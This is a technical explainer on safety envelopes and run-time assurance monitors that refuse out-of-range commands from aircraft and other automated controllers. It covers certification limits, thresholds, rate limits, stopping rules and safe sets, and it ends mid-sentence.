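# Safety envelopes for automated controllers: how out-of-range commands are refused and alerted in aircraft, vehicles and plants

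## What an output envelope is and where it sits

An output envelope is the set of commands that an automated controller is allowed to send to the machine it drives. A separate component, the envelope monitor, checks each command before it reaches the machine and refuses any that falls outside the envelope. Refusal means only that the monitor does not pass the command on as sent; what the machine receives instead depends on the design. Engineers use arrangements like this in aircraft, road vehicles and industrial plants. The source of the commands, called the primary controller, may be a person, a conventional program or a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training (usually of a neural network) rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

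An imaginary turboprop airliner has three limits: a ceiling of 25,000 feet, a climb rate of at most 3,000 feet per minute, and an engine torque (the turning force on the propeller shaft) of at most 100% of its rated value. The aircraft is cruising at 18,000 feet when its controller sends a new target altitude of 27,000 feet. The monitor refuses the target because it is 2,000 feet above the ceiling, so the target never reaches the equipment that moves the elevators and the engine controls. In one design the aircraft stays at 18,000 feet, the last target that passed the check. In another the monitor substitutes 25,000 feet, the nearest permitted value.

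Either way, the crew should receive an alert. A useful one would give the requested altitude, the limit and what the aircraft is now doing, because an aircraft that levels off at an altitude nobody selected can look like a fault. The crew may then exceed the ceiling only if it is a soft limit, which resists but can be overridden, rather than a hard limit, which an operator cannot exceed. Nothing dangerous has happened when the command is refused, since even at its maximum climb rate the aircraft would need two minutes and twenty seconds to reach 25,000 feet.

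### The control loop

The check is one step in a loop that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure altitude, speed, attitude and torque, and send the measurements to both the primary controller and the monitor. The controller works out a command from the measurements and its goal, and sends it to the monitor. The monitor then sends a single command to the actuators, which are the motors and valves that move the control surfaces and set the engine's fuel flow. The sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the loop repeats.

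*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the controller's command the desired input, $u_{des}$, and the command that leaves the monitor the actual input, $u_{act}$. The monitor is a rule that turns $u_{des}$ and the machine's condition, $x$, into $u_{act}$. It must keep $x$ within the limits and, subject to that, keep $u_{act}$ as close as possible to $u_{des}$. Designers commonly measure closeness by the size of the difference between the two inputs. In ordinary flight the inputs are equal, and the monitor has no effect on the aircraft.

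The names for the primary controller and its monitor vary a good deal between fields. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind an aviation standard for such systems, which calls the controller the "complex function" and the monitor the "safety monitor". The standard's architecture also includes an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency before the monitor uses it. According to ASTM (2021), the organisation that publishes the standard, the monitor may watch the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. In a cargo-drone project at the German Aerospace Center, the monitor watches the effect on the aircraft and ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a geographical boundary, regardless of the controller's commands.

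### Limits on commands and limits on condition

A command limit restricts what the controller may send, while a condition limit restricts what the machine may do, whatever the cause. The turboprop's ceiling is both, because neither the target altitude nor the aircraft itself may be above 25,000 feet. A strong updraught can carry the aircraft above the ceiling without any faulty command. Torque can also exceed its limit this way, because the torque produced by a given power setting changes with air density and airspeed.

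Many familiar safety devices respond only to a physical condition, regardless of what was commanded. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the examples of a circuit breaker, which opens when the current grows too large, and an anti-lock brake, which starts pumping when the wheels skid.

Hobbs and colleagues write condition limits as quantities that must never fall below zero. For the turboprop, with $h$ for altitude in feet, $c$ for climb rate in feet per minute and $q$ for torque in per cent, they are:

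$25{,}000 - h \ge 0$, $\quad 3{,}000 - c \ge 0$, $\quad 100 - q \ge 0$

Comparing each command with a fixed number will not keep the aircraft inside these limits. Suppose it is at 24,900 feet and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. Its altitude, climb rate and torque are all in range, and so is the command to keep climbing at that rate. Two seconds later the aircraft is at its ceiling and still climbing. To level off within the last 100 feet, it would have to reduce its climb rate by 12.5 feet per second every second. That is a downward acceleration of about 0.4 g, a rough push-over for a passenger aircraft.

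The permitted climb command has to shrink as the aircraft nears its ceiling, so an output envelope may depend on the machine's present condition. The condition limits describe what people want to prevent, and the envelope translates them, moment by moment, into what the controller may send. Most of the difficulty is in finding the safe set, the conditions from which the machine can still stay within its limits indefinitely.

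### Levels of checking

A highly automated aircraft has several layers of controllers, and the output of each layer is the target for the one below. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for an unmanned aircraft, with four levels and a monitor at each. The table applies those levels to the turboprop.

| Level | What the monitor checks | A command it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | Whether the assigned task is safe | A route over terrain that the aircraft can clear only above 25,000 ft |
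| Flight management | Whether the points along the path are safe | A waypoint at 27,000 ft |
| Guidance (flight path) | Commands that steer the aircraft from point to point | A climb at 3,400 ft/min |
| Inner loop (control surfaces and engine) | Commands that affect stability and the machine itself | A torque of 104% |

A check near the top has plenty of time to act, and a crew can easily understand its refusals. However, it cannot detect errors that arise further down. For example, a flight plan that stays below 25,000 feet can still lead to a torque command of 104%. A check at the bottom covers everything that reaches the actuators, but it may have only a fraction of a second to act and has no information about the purpose of a command.

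Recent papers disagree about where the check should go. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) puts it at the control surfaces of a small aircraft with a partly learned controller. If a manoeuvre would exceed the aircraft's roll or pitch limits, the check changes the surface commands, even though the aircraft will then follow its target less accurately; otherwise it passes them through untouched. A further mechanism stops the learned part from trying to correct these changes as errors. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) argues for checking the target that the controller receives, one step earlier. Changing the controller's output alters how the whole loop behaves and may undo stability margins that engineers have already established. Protection is easier to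 add to an existing aircraft if the check changes only the target and leaves the controller as it was.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because one level's output is the next level's target. For example, the turboprop's flight-management software outputs 27,000 feet, and its autopilot takes that altitude as its target.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting learned controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. Filtering the controllers' actions gave no measurable gain in safety, while correcting their position inputs by assuming the worst case reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%. According to the paper, the action filter looked only one step ahead, so it discarded the multi-step avoidance manoeuvres that the controllers had learned in training. The result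 is therefore stronger evidence against filters that look only a short way ahead than against output checks in general.

### Why the monitor is separate

Run-time assurance means keeping an unverified controller safe by monitoring and correcting it during operation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents it as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which a manufacturer uses design records and tests to show that the software will behave as required before the aircraft enters service. Manufacturers can't always show this for complicated software. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 100,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

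The argument for a separate monitor is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and they set a timer. If it finishes in time, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the list fails the check or the program runs late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person does the fast sorting.

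There may be no way to tell whether a controller's command is the correct one. Sha proposes checking instead whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Likewise, the turboprop's monitor does not need to assess whether 24,000 feet is a wise altitude for today's winds. It can stay small largely because it does not consider fuel, comfort or punctuality. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a monitor does not become harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again whenever they change the controller.

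This benefit depends on keeping the monitor separate from the controller. Sha requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs on time. A monitor that shares memory with the turboprop's controller, or waits behind it for processor time, may fail at the same moment. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor must meet the same assurance level as the function it bounds. A safety-critical controller therefore needs a monitor built to the most demanding level, although the monitor is a smaller component to verify.

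A monitor also adds parts that can fail and openings for a cyber attack, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple, testable controller would do. They also say that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself. For example, a monitor could keep a turboprop below its ceiling even if the controller requested 27,000 feet every ten minutes, but no airline would want to operate an aircraft with such an unreliable controller.

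The idea took about a century to reach this form. In 1912 the Sperry Corporation developed the first gyroscopic autopilot, which could hold an aircraft straight and level on a compass course. Fly-by-wire, which puts a computer between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, later gave designers a place to refuse a command, and the Airbus A320 became the first airliner with full flight-envelope protection. In the A320, the primary controller was the pilot. In 1995 Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described their Simplex architecture, intended to let operators of factories and defence systems install new control software in a running system and survive errors in it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to the same idea in 2013. The following year the Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic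 ground collision avoidance system, which in May 2016 recovered an aircraft whose student pilot had lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) made the approach a standard for drones, and the 2021 edition dropped the word "unmanned" from its title. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reported fourteen test scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16, in which a filter held the aircraft within acceleration, altitude and geographical limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

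### How a learned controller differs

The pilot being supervised in those F-16 flights was human. A learned controller presents a different difficulty, which is easiest to see by comparison with a conventional autopilot. Part of an autopilot's altitude control might be one written rule that commands a climb rate, in feet per minute, of twice the remaining height in feet, up to a maximum of 3,000. At 1,000 feet below the target, the rule gives 2,000 feet per minute. At 1,500 feet or more below, it gives 3,000. An engineer can read the largest possible output from the rule. Real autopilots contain many interacting rules, but someone wrote each one for a stated reason.

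A neural network has thousands or millions of numerical weights instead of such rules. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the controller tries out actions over many practice runs and receives a score for each, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the score. Once training stops, most such networks give the same command whenever they receive the same measurements, but engineers have no short description from which to work out the command in a situation that nobody tried. Twelve measurements with a thousand distinguishable values each give 10³⁶ possible situations. A conventional autopilot faces just as many, but engineers can use its rules to analyse many situations at once. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable efforts to prove neural-network controllers safe, but judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

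Designers can still cap a network's output by adding a final mathematical step that keeps every value within a fixed range. This would ensure that the turboprop's controller never commands more than 100% torque. The cap limits the range of commands but not when the controller can issue each one, so it allows a climb at 3,000 feet per minute at both 10,000 feet and 24,900 feet. Penalizing the network during training for breaking limits also helps, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this guarantees nothing once the controller is in service.

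Some controllers also keep learning after they enter service. One example in the ASTM standard is an autopilot that adjusts itself in flight. Even if someone could list all its outputs, the list would go out of date. The example places a monitor and a backup controller around the autopilot, with the pilot as a second fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the example to a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration.

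A monitor can work without such a list because it judges each command as it arrives. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture meant to keep any surprises left in the learned component from affecting safety. The architecture protects only against dangers that someone has written down as a limit. For example, the turboprop's three limits would not stop its controller from flying to the wrong airport at an acceptable altitude of 20,000 feet.

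## How the permitted ranges are set and authorised

A range such as the turboprop's 25,000-foot ceiling is usually the last in a series of limits, each at or inside the one before it. The physical limit is the point at which something breaks, stalls or stops working. The certified limit is the most severe condition in which the manufacturer has shown a regulator that the machine remains safe. Crews must respect the operating limit, which often leaves room for gusts and mistakes. The range given to the automation may be narrower still, because a monitor takes time to act and a person may have to take over. Road vehicles and industrial plants have similar series of limits, with traffic law and plant licences in place of an aircraft's certificate.

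The design speeds of a large aeroplane show how the margins are set. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires the structure to be strong enough up to a design dive speed, $V_D$. EASA's *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* and the rules that follow it require the design cruising speed, $V_C$, to be lower. A manufacturer can either keep $V_C$ at or below 80% of $V_D$ or calculate a margin. For an aeroplane without automatic high-speed protection, the calculation assumes that the aircraft is disturbed at $V_C$, flies for 20 seconds along a path 7.5° below the original one, and is then pulled up at 1.5 g. The margin must cover the speed gained and must also be enough for instrument errors, differences between aircraft of the same model, and gusts. One accepted gust allowance is a roughly head-on gust of 50 feet per second (about 30 knots) at altitudes up to 20,000 feet.

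The crew's limit is the maximum operating speed, $V_{MO}$. Under EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and its companion rules, $V_{MO}$ must not exceed $V_C$ and must be far enough below $V_D$ to make accidentally exceeding $V_D$ highly improbable. If $V_D$ were 300 knots, the 80% rule would put $V_{MO}$ at no more than 240 knots. A designer might then limit the autopilot to 230 knots so that a moderate gust does not push the aircraft past $V_{MO}$.

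Each step relies on different evidence. Analysis gives the loads on the structure and the speed gained in the dive. Ground tests establish what an engine can deliver and endure. Flight tests show how the aircraft handles, and the manufacturer may have to widen the gap between $V_{MO}$ and $V_D$ as a result. According to *Additional information and links*, a set of notes for a 2026 conference, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance and sends EASA its test plans and analysis reports. EASA approves the design once it is satisfied. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has this role in the United States.

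Crews find the operating limits in the Aeroplane Flight Manual, which EASA's *CS 25.1581 General* defines as an approved document. The US rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1583 Operating limitations* (2014) and the sections around it, require manufacturers to keep the approved parts of the manual clearly separate from the rest. Section 91.9 of the US operating rules, which *Relevant FARs* reproduces, prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft without complying with the limits in its approved manual.

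### Altitude, climb rate and load factor

A manufacturer must establish an aircraft's maximum operating altitude from the most restrictive of the characteristics EASA lists, which are flight, structural, powerplant, functional and equipment characteristics. A turboprop's ceiling might depend on how much cabin pressure the fuselage can hold, even if the engines could take the aircraft higher. The regulator approves the limit with the rest of the design, and the flight manual must include it.

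The European list of operating limits does not include a maximum climb rate. The climb rules instead limit takeoff weight so that an aircraft can climb fast enough at the given altitude and temperature. The turboprop's designers would therefore have no certified figure on which to base its limit of 3,000 feet per minute. They would have to derive it from other limits, such as speed and pitch angle, or from how quickly the aircraft must be able to level off.

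Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, expressed in g. EASA uses a large aeroplane's maximum take-off weight to calculate the minimum upward load factor that its structure must withstand, which is always between 2.5 and 3.8 g. The manufacturer shows by analysis and testing that the structure can withstand this load factor, and crews can find the proven value in the flight manual.

Limits in the flight-control software can also help determine how strong the structure must be. A manufacturer may use lower load factors if the design makes it impossible to exceed them in flight, and EASA accepts software limits as evidence for the load calculation if the manufacturer can substantiate them. EASA treats high-speed protection in a similar way. If that protection fails, crews may have to observe a lower $V_{MO}$. A manufacturer that relies on this arrangement must show that such failures are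 rare, ensure that the aircraft alerts the pilots to them, and put instructions for the lower speed in the flight manual.

Keeping each quantity in range does not always protect an aircraft's structure. The US flight manual rule includes a warning that rapid, large, alternating control inputs can break an aircraft at any speed, even below the speed at which a pilot may use full control. A monitor that checks only the size of each rudder command could pass every command in such a sequence.

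### Engine power

Engines have their own certificates. Under *§ 33.7* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the head of the FAA establishes an engine's ratings and limits and records them in its type certificate data sheet. The FAA's *Ratings and Operating Limitations for Turbine Engines* (2010) explains that the manufacturer first selects the power ratings it wants and the torque, shaft-speed and gas-temperature limits for each. It then tests the engine and may have to change or add a limit as a result. The rated power must be the lowest that any engine of that model may be expected to produce. An aircraft's limits for the engine may be stricter than the engine's own limits, but never looser.

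Engine limits often specify how long a value may last. The FAA's sample data sheet for a helicopter engine allows 450 pound-feet of torque continuously, 500 at take-off power, and 700 in a transient of up to 10 seconds. A monitor that compared torque only with 500 would refuse harmless peaks as the engine accelerates, while one that used only 700 could allow damaging torque for minutes. The monitor therefore needs a timer and, for some limits, a count of how often the engine has exceeded the steady value.

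Many engines have a control computer that enforces such limits by controlling fuel flow. The turboprop's computer might calculate the fuel flow for the requested power, then reduce it if torque, shaft speed or gas temperature would exceed its limit. Because such a computer may behave differently after a fault, the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 CFR Part 33*) requires the engine maker to describe its primary, alternate and backup modes and the limitations of each. A designer who lets a learned controller command power needs to know which of these modes still enforce the limits.

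The FAA does not accept an engine configuration that limits take-off power to less than its rated value, and the crew must be able to reach that power with a simple movement of the power lever. An aircraft manufacturer that wants a lower cap must seek approval under the aircraft rules. EASA does not require a published limit for some additional engine parameters if the installation's design prevents the engine from exceeding that limit in normal operation.

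### Limits that move

Several limits depend on the aircraft's condition. Weight affects the manoeuvring speed, above which crews should not use full control. EASA defines the design value, $V_A$, as at least

$V_A = V_{S1}\sqrt{n}$

where $V_{S1}$ is the stalling speed with flaps retracted and $n$ is the permitted load factor. Lift rises with the square of speed, so at this speed the wing stalls just as it reaches $n$. For a stalling speed of 100 knots and a load factor of 2.5 g, the result is 158 knots. If the aircraft becomes 20% lighter, its stalling speed falls to 89 knots and $V_A$ to 141 knots. At 158 knots the lighter aircraft could reach 3.1 g before its wing stalled. A fixed limit based on full tanks would thus be too high near the end of the flight.

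Air density changes both speed and power limits. At high altitude, where sound travels more slowly in the colder air, the speed limit is usually a Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) instead of an airspeed. Many engines deliver constant rated power only up to a certain outside temperature, which the FAA calls the "corner point". Above that temperature, the engine reaches a temperature or shaft-speed limit before it reaches rated power, so the available power falls.

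Extended flaps add lift at low speed, but fast air can overload them, so each flap setting has its own maximum speed. An engine failure tightens some limits and relaxes others. The remaining engine pushes the nose to one side, and the rudder needs enough airspeed to hold the aircraft straight, so the crew must stay above a minimum control speed. But the FAA may allow an aeroplane's working engine to stay at take-off power for 10 minutes instead of the usual five.

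When a speed limit depends on weight, loading, altitude or Mach number, EASA requires a separate value for each critical combination of these factors. An envelope monitor can store the values as tables, but it needs trustworthy measurements of the factors to use them.

### From a certified limit to a threshold

A monitor has to act before the machine reaches its limit. In an illustrative case, an engine has a certified exhaust-temperature limit of 900 °C, and its monitor reduces the fuel flow when the measured temperature reaches a threshold. The temperature probe has a random error of 8 °C, and the electronics that read it have a random error of 5 °C. After the monitor acts, the exhaust temperature rises another 12 °C before it starts to fall.

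The two errors are independent and will rarely both be at their worst in the same direction. Engineers therefore often combine such errors by root-sum-square, which gives a smaller total than adding them:

$\sqrt{8^2 + 5^2} \approx 9.4$ °C

The overshoot follows every intervention, so it comes off in full:

$900 - 12 - 9.4 \approx 879$ °C

Simply adding the errors would have given 875 °C. What the 8 and 5 stand for matters more than how they are combined. If they are standard deviations of bell-shaped errors, the reading will be more than 9.4 °C too low about one time in six, and the exhaust will then pass 900 °C despite the monitor. Allowing three standard deviations would reduce this to about one intervention in 740 but would lower the threshold to 860 °C. Root-sum-square also does not suit a constant error. If the probe always read 6 °C low, the designer would have to subtract all 6 °C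 and set the threshold at 873 °C.

A designer can also subtract the same error twice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires engine limits to account for the accuracy of the control system and instruments. The designer should therefore find out which errors the 900 °C figure already allows for before subtracting anything from it.

### The Cessna R182 study

In *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, Skoog and Hook (2019) give a reason for each number in an automation range, which is rare in published work. They wanted to let small aircraft use cheaper autopilots, with a certified monitor that would disconnect the autopilot and return control to the pilot. Adaptive Aerospace Group, a research company, proposed the range for its 1979 Cessna R182, a light single-engined aircraft. The aircraft's existing autopilot was certified but took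 no account of airspeed. If the engine produced too little power for a commanded climb, the autopilot could keep trying to hold the climb until the aircraft stalled.

| Quantity | Proposed range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, flaps and wheels up | 80–160 knots | 20 knots above the stall; top of the normal speed range in smooth air |
| Speed, flaps at 10° | 80–135 knots | Upper value 5 knots below the flap limit |
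| Speed, flaps at 20° | 65–90 knots | Upper value 5 knots below the flap limit |
| Speed, flaps at 40° | 60–90 knots | Upper value 5 knots below the flap limit |
| Bank angle | Up to 30° | Allows normal autopilot turns and is easy to recover from |
| Pitch angle | 15° up to 5° down | Upper value 5° above the lift-off angle |
| Load factor | 0.75–1.25 g | A level turn at 30° of bank, plus 0.1 g |
| Time to reach a speed limit | At least 5 seconds | Pilot needs time to respond; a warning comes at 8 seconds |
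| Climb or descent rate | Undecided | Other limits may already cover it |

Most of these values are well inside what the aircraft can do, because the monitor might disconnect the autopilot with little or no warning and the pilot would then have to recognise the situation and recover. An autopilot also doesn't need steep turns or hard pull-ups in normal flight. The five-second rule makes the range depend on acceleration as well as speed. An aircraft gaining 2 knots per second would trigger a disconnection at 150 knots instead of 160.

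Most small aircraft do not measure flap position electronically, which makes it harder to set speed limits for a monitor. A monitor that had to be safe at every flap setting would need to use the highest of the minimum speeds, 80 knots, and the lowest of the maximum speeds, 90 knots. The aircraft could not cruise within that range. The study instead recommends two versions of the monitor's logic, one for aircraft that measure flap position and one for those that do not.

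The study calls the numbers "initial thoughts" and reports no flight results for them. It describes the five- and eight-second times as needing more research, and several other entries as needing further consideration. The table is a useful example of how engineers work out a range, but weak evidence that these values are right.

### Too tight or too wide

The Cessna's 80-knot minimum may be too high. Skoog and Hook point out that it is above the aircraft's best glide speed, at which it travels farthest without power. If the engine failed and the autopilot slowed the aircraft to its best glide speed, the monitor would disconnect the autopilot while the pilot was busy looking for somewhere to land.

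A tight range can also take away performance that an aircraft needs. Suppose a worn engine has to run at 885 °C to produce its rated power. That is within its 900 °C limit, but a monitor with a threshold of 879 °C would reduce the fuel flow and leave the aircraft short of power. On take-off with another engine failed, the loss of power could be more dangerous than a slightly hot exhaust. Tight ranges can cause frequent warnings too, and EASA requires manufacturers to set a recommended speed for turbulence low enough that ordinary speed changes do not trigger the overspeed warning too often.

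Setting a range too wide leaves too little time to recover. A second case study in Skoog and Hook's report, by the University of Tulsa, calculates this for a simplified aircraft that can only roll. The bank angle must not exceed 90°, and the pilot takes over after the monitor disconnects the autopilot. If $p$ is the roll rate towards the limit in degrees per second and $t$ is the pilot's reaction time in seconds, the study's equations put the latest safe bank angle for disconnection at:

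$\phi = 90 - \dfrac{p}{2} + 22.5\,\ln\!\left(1 + \dfrac{p\,e^{-2t}}{45}\right)$

At a roll rate of 40 degrees per second, the controller could disconnect as late as 84° if the pilot reacted instantly. It would have to disconnect by 76° if the pilot needed half a second, and by 70° if the pilot did nothing, so that the aircraft's natural damping alone could stop the roll in time. If the designer chose 84° and the pilot took half a second, the aircraft would roll to about 98°. The model treats roll as independent of all other motion, so these angles would not apply to a real aircraft. The effect of reaction time would still apply, but the study uses half a second only for demonstration.

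### Changing a limit after approval

To change an approved limit, a manufacturer has to supply new evidence for it. The FAA then revises the engine's data sheet, which it keeps up to date for as long as the engine is in service. If no existing rating fits, the manufacturer can ask for a special condition. The FAA used one to approve a 30-minute power rating for a helicopter engine, so that crews could hover for longer during search and rescue.

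A revised rule does not necessarily apply to older machines. Some helicopter engines have an emergency rating that provides extra power for two and a half minutes after another engine fails. Since October 2008 the rules have allowed newly certified engines to use this rating more than once in a flight, but engines certified earlier may still use it only once. Two monitors with the same torque limits could therefore need to count uses of the rating differently.

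The new value also has to reach the monitor. If a regulator lowered the turboprop's ceiling to 23,000 feet and an airline updated only the flight manual, the monitor would still accept a target of 24,000 feet. Airlines therefore need to control the monitor's stored values as carefully as its software, and check them against the current manual.

Neither a learned controller nor its training process should be able to alter the stored limits. If the controller performs well close to a limit, the manufacturer may have a reason to apply for a wider range. The monitor should continue to enforce the old range until the regulator approves the new one.

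## How a command is checked against the envelope

An envelope monitor can compare a command with a fixed minimum and maximum, limit how quickly the command changes, apply a range that depends on the machine's current condition, or predict the command's effects. Each later check catches errors that the simpler ones miss, but needs more information.

### Fixed ranges and rates of change

A fixed check compares a command with a lower and an upper limit. The turboprop's monitor passes a torque command of 98% and refuses one of 104%, without using a model of the aircraft or any measurements from it. Antonakis and Kraïem write in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* that engineers usually tune the functions that enforce such limits by hand, which is slow and expensive, especially for aircraft with unusual shapes.

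A fixed range works best for a quantity that closely follows its command. In the F-16 tests, Singletary and colleagues simply restricted the commanded load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g to keep the actual load factor in that range. In their model, the load factor approaches the commanded value gradually and never passes it. The real actuators were more complicated, and the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. A narrower command range would have prevented this.

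A rate limit compares each command with an earlier one. If $u_k$ is the new command, $u_{k-1}$ is the last command that the monitor passed, $r$ is the highest permitted rate of change and $\Delta t$ is the time between commands, the monitor requires:

$|u_k - u_{k-1}| \le r\,\Delta t$

Suppose the turboprop's torque may change by at most 10 percentage points per second and its controller sends 20 commands a second. Each command may differ from the last by at most half a percentage point. A jump from 40% to 95% fails the check, although both values are in range. The monitor has to compare each command with the last one it passed. If it used the last one requested instead, a second request for 95% would pass.

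Rate limits can slow the response to an emergency. At 10 percentage points per second, the turboprop would need six seconds to go from 40% torque to full power. A rate limit slows the alternating rudder inputs that can break an aircraft, but it does not rule them out. The monitor would have to keep a record of recent reversals to do that.

### Stopping before a limit

In the earlier example, a fixed check can pass a climb at 24,900 feet that only a rough push-over would stop in time. A rate check does not help, because a command to keep climbing at the same rate involves no change. The aircraft would have to start levelling off well below that height to do so gently.

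Suppose the turboprop is at 24,700 feet, 300 feet below its limit, and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. If it levels off at a comfortable 0.1 g, its climb rate falls by 3.22 feet per second every second, so leveling off takes 15.5 seconds. It climbs at an average of 25 feet per second during that time and gains about 390 feet, which takes it past the limit. If two seconds pass before the aircraft begins to respond, it gains another 100 feet.

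For a machine approaching a limit at speed $v$, which it can reduce at a rate $a$, the remaining distance $d$ must satisfy:

$d \ge \dfrac{v^2}{2a}$

A delay of $t$ seconds adds $vt$ to the right-hand side. With no delay, halving the climb rate to 1,500 feet per minute cuts the distance to a quarter, about 97 feet, because the speed is squared. The same reasoning gives the minimum following distance for road vehicles.

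A designer can also use the rule to find the highest safe climb rate at each altitude. Without a delay, this rate is $\sqrt{2ad}$. The table gives the results for the turboprop at 0.1 g, rounded to the nearest 10 feet per minute.

| Distance below the ceiling | Highest climb rate, no delay | Highest climb rate, two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 3,000 ft/min (the fixed limit) | 3,000 ft/min (the fixed limit) |
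| 300 ft | 2,640 ft/min | 2,280 ft/min |
| 100 ft | 1,520 ft/min | 1,180 ft/min |
| 25 ft | 760 ft/min | 470 ft/min |

When a monitor uses these values, its range depends on the aircraft's current condition. The calculation is still short, but the monitor now relies on an altitude measurement that could be wrong.

The range need not follow the stopping formula exactly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft that must stay at least 500 metres from another one. Its speed limit is 0.5 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of separation, with speed and separation each measured along the axis where it is larger. The spacecraft may travel at up to 4.6 metres per second at a separation of 2 kilometres, but only 1.5 metres per second at 500 metres.

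The turboprop at 24,700 feet could still stay below its ceiling by levelling off harder, either at 0.13 g immediately or at 0.19 g after a two-second delay. So whether its condition counts as safe depends on which manoeuvres the designer allows.

### The safe set

Hobbs and colleagues use the term "constraint set" for all the conditions that are within the limits at a given moment. The safe set is usually smaller. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away has not hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set, but it cannot stop in time, so it is outside the safe set.

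A set of conditions is forward invariant under a control law if a machine that starts in the set and follows that law never leaves it. In symbols, for a set $C_S$ and a machine whose condition at time $t$ is $x(t)$:

$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0$

A safe set must be forward invariant and lie within the constraint set. A set is viable, or control invariant, if the machine can carry out at least one control law that makes the set forward invariant. The largest viable set within the constraint set is the viability kernel. If a machine is outside the kernel, no controller can keep it within the constraint set indefinitely.

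The standard example is the double integrator, an object that moves along a line and whose acceleration is the command. Hobbs and colleagues place an obstacle at position zero and let the object approach from the negative side. Its position is $x_1$, its velocity is $x_2$ and its acceleration can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. The constraint set contains every condition with $-x_1 \ge 0$. The viability kernel contains every condition that satisfies:

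$-2x_1 - x_2^2 \ge 0 \quad \text{if } x_2 > 0$

$-x_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{if } x_2 \le 0$

With $d = -x_1$ and $v = x_2$, the first line becomes $d \ge v^2/2$, which is the stopping rule with $a = 1$. An object 8 units from the obstacle may approach it at speeds up to 4. The second line covers an object at rest or moving away, which only has to be on the correct side of the obstacle.

Full braking makes this set forward invariant. The distance $d$ shrinks at rate $v$, and since $v$ falls by 1 in each unit of time, $v^2/2$ also shrinks at rate $v$. The difference $d - v^2/2$ therefore stays constant, and if it starts at zero or above, the object stops at or before the obstacle. Weaker brakes would make the kernel smaller. If the turboprop could level off at only 0.05 g, it would need about 780 feet.

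To use a safe set, a monitor has to check the condition a command would lead to. Suppose the turboprop is climbing at 50 feet per second, has reached 24,610 feet and can respond without delay. It has 390 feet left before its 25,000-foot limit and needs 388 to level off, so it is safe now. If the monitor checks commands ten times a second, another step at the same climb rate would take the aircraft to 24,615 feet and leave only 385 feet. The monitor therefore refuses the command while the aircraft still has room to level off.

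### Computing the safe set in advance

Engineers can compute a safe set before the machine enters service and store it as a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. The monitor passes a command if $h(x_{next}) \ge 0$, where $x_{next}$ is the machine's condition one step later. This check usually takes little computation, because the monitor evaluates one formula or looks up one table.

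To confirm that a proposed set is forward invariant, engineers can check its boundary, where $h = 0$. Under suitable mathematical conditions, the machine cannot leave the set if $h$ is not decreasing at any point on that boundary. Finding a good set is much harder. One family of methods divides the conditions into a grid and works out which grid points are safe. The F-16 model used by Singletary and colleagues has eight variables, including altitude, pitch, bank and load factor. With 100 values for each variable, the grid would have 10¹⁶ points. They conclude that this growth in grid size rules out such methods for systems with many variables.

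Faster methods tend to find a safe set that is smaller than necessary. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a mass on a damped spring must keep both its position and its velocity between −1 and 1. A stability calculation gives an elliptical safe set that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some conditions outside the ellipse are also safe, but a monitor that used only the ellipse would refuse commands leading to them.

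### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

A monitor can instead test individual conditions during operation. It predicts where the command would take the machine after one step, then simulates a backup manoeuvre from there for $T$ seconds. The command passes if the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a region that engineers already know to be safe. Singletary and colleagues combine the two requirements into one margin, which must not be negative:

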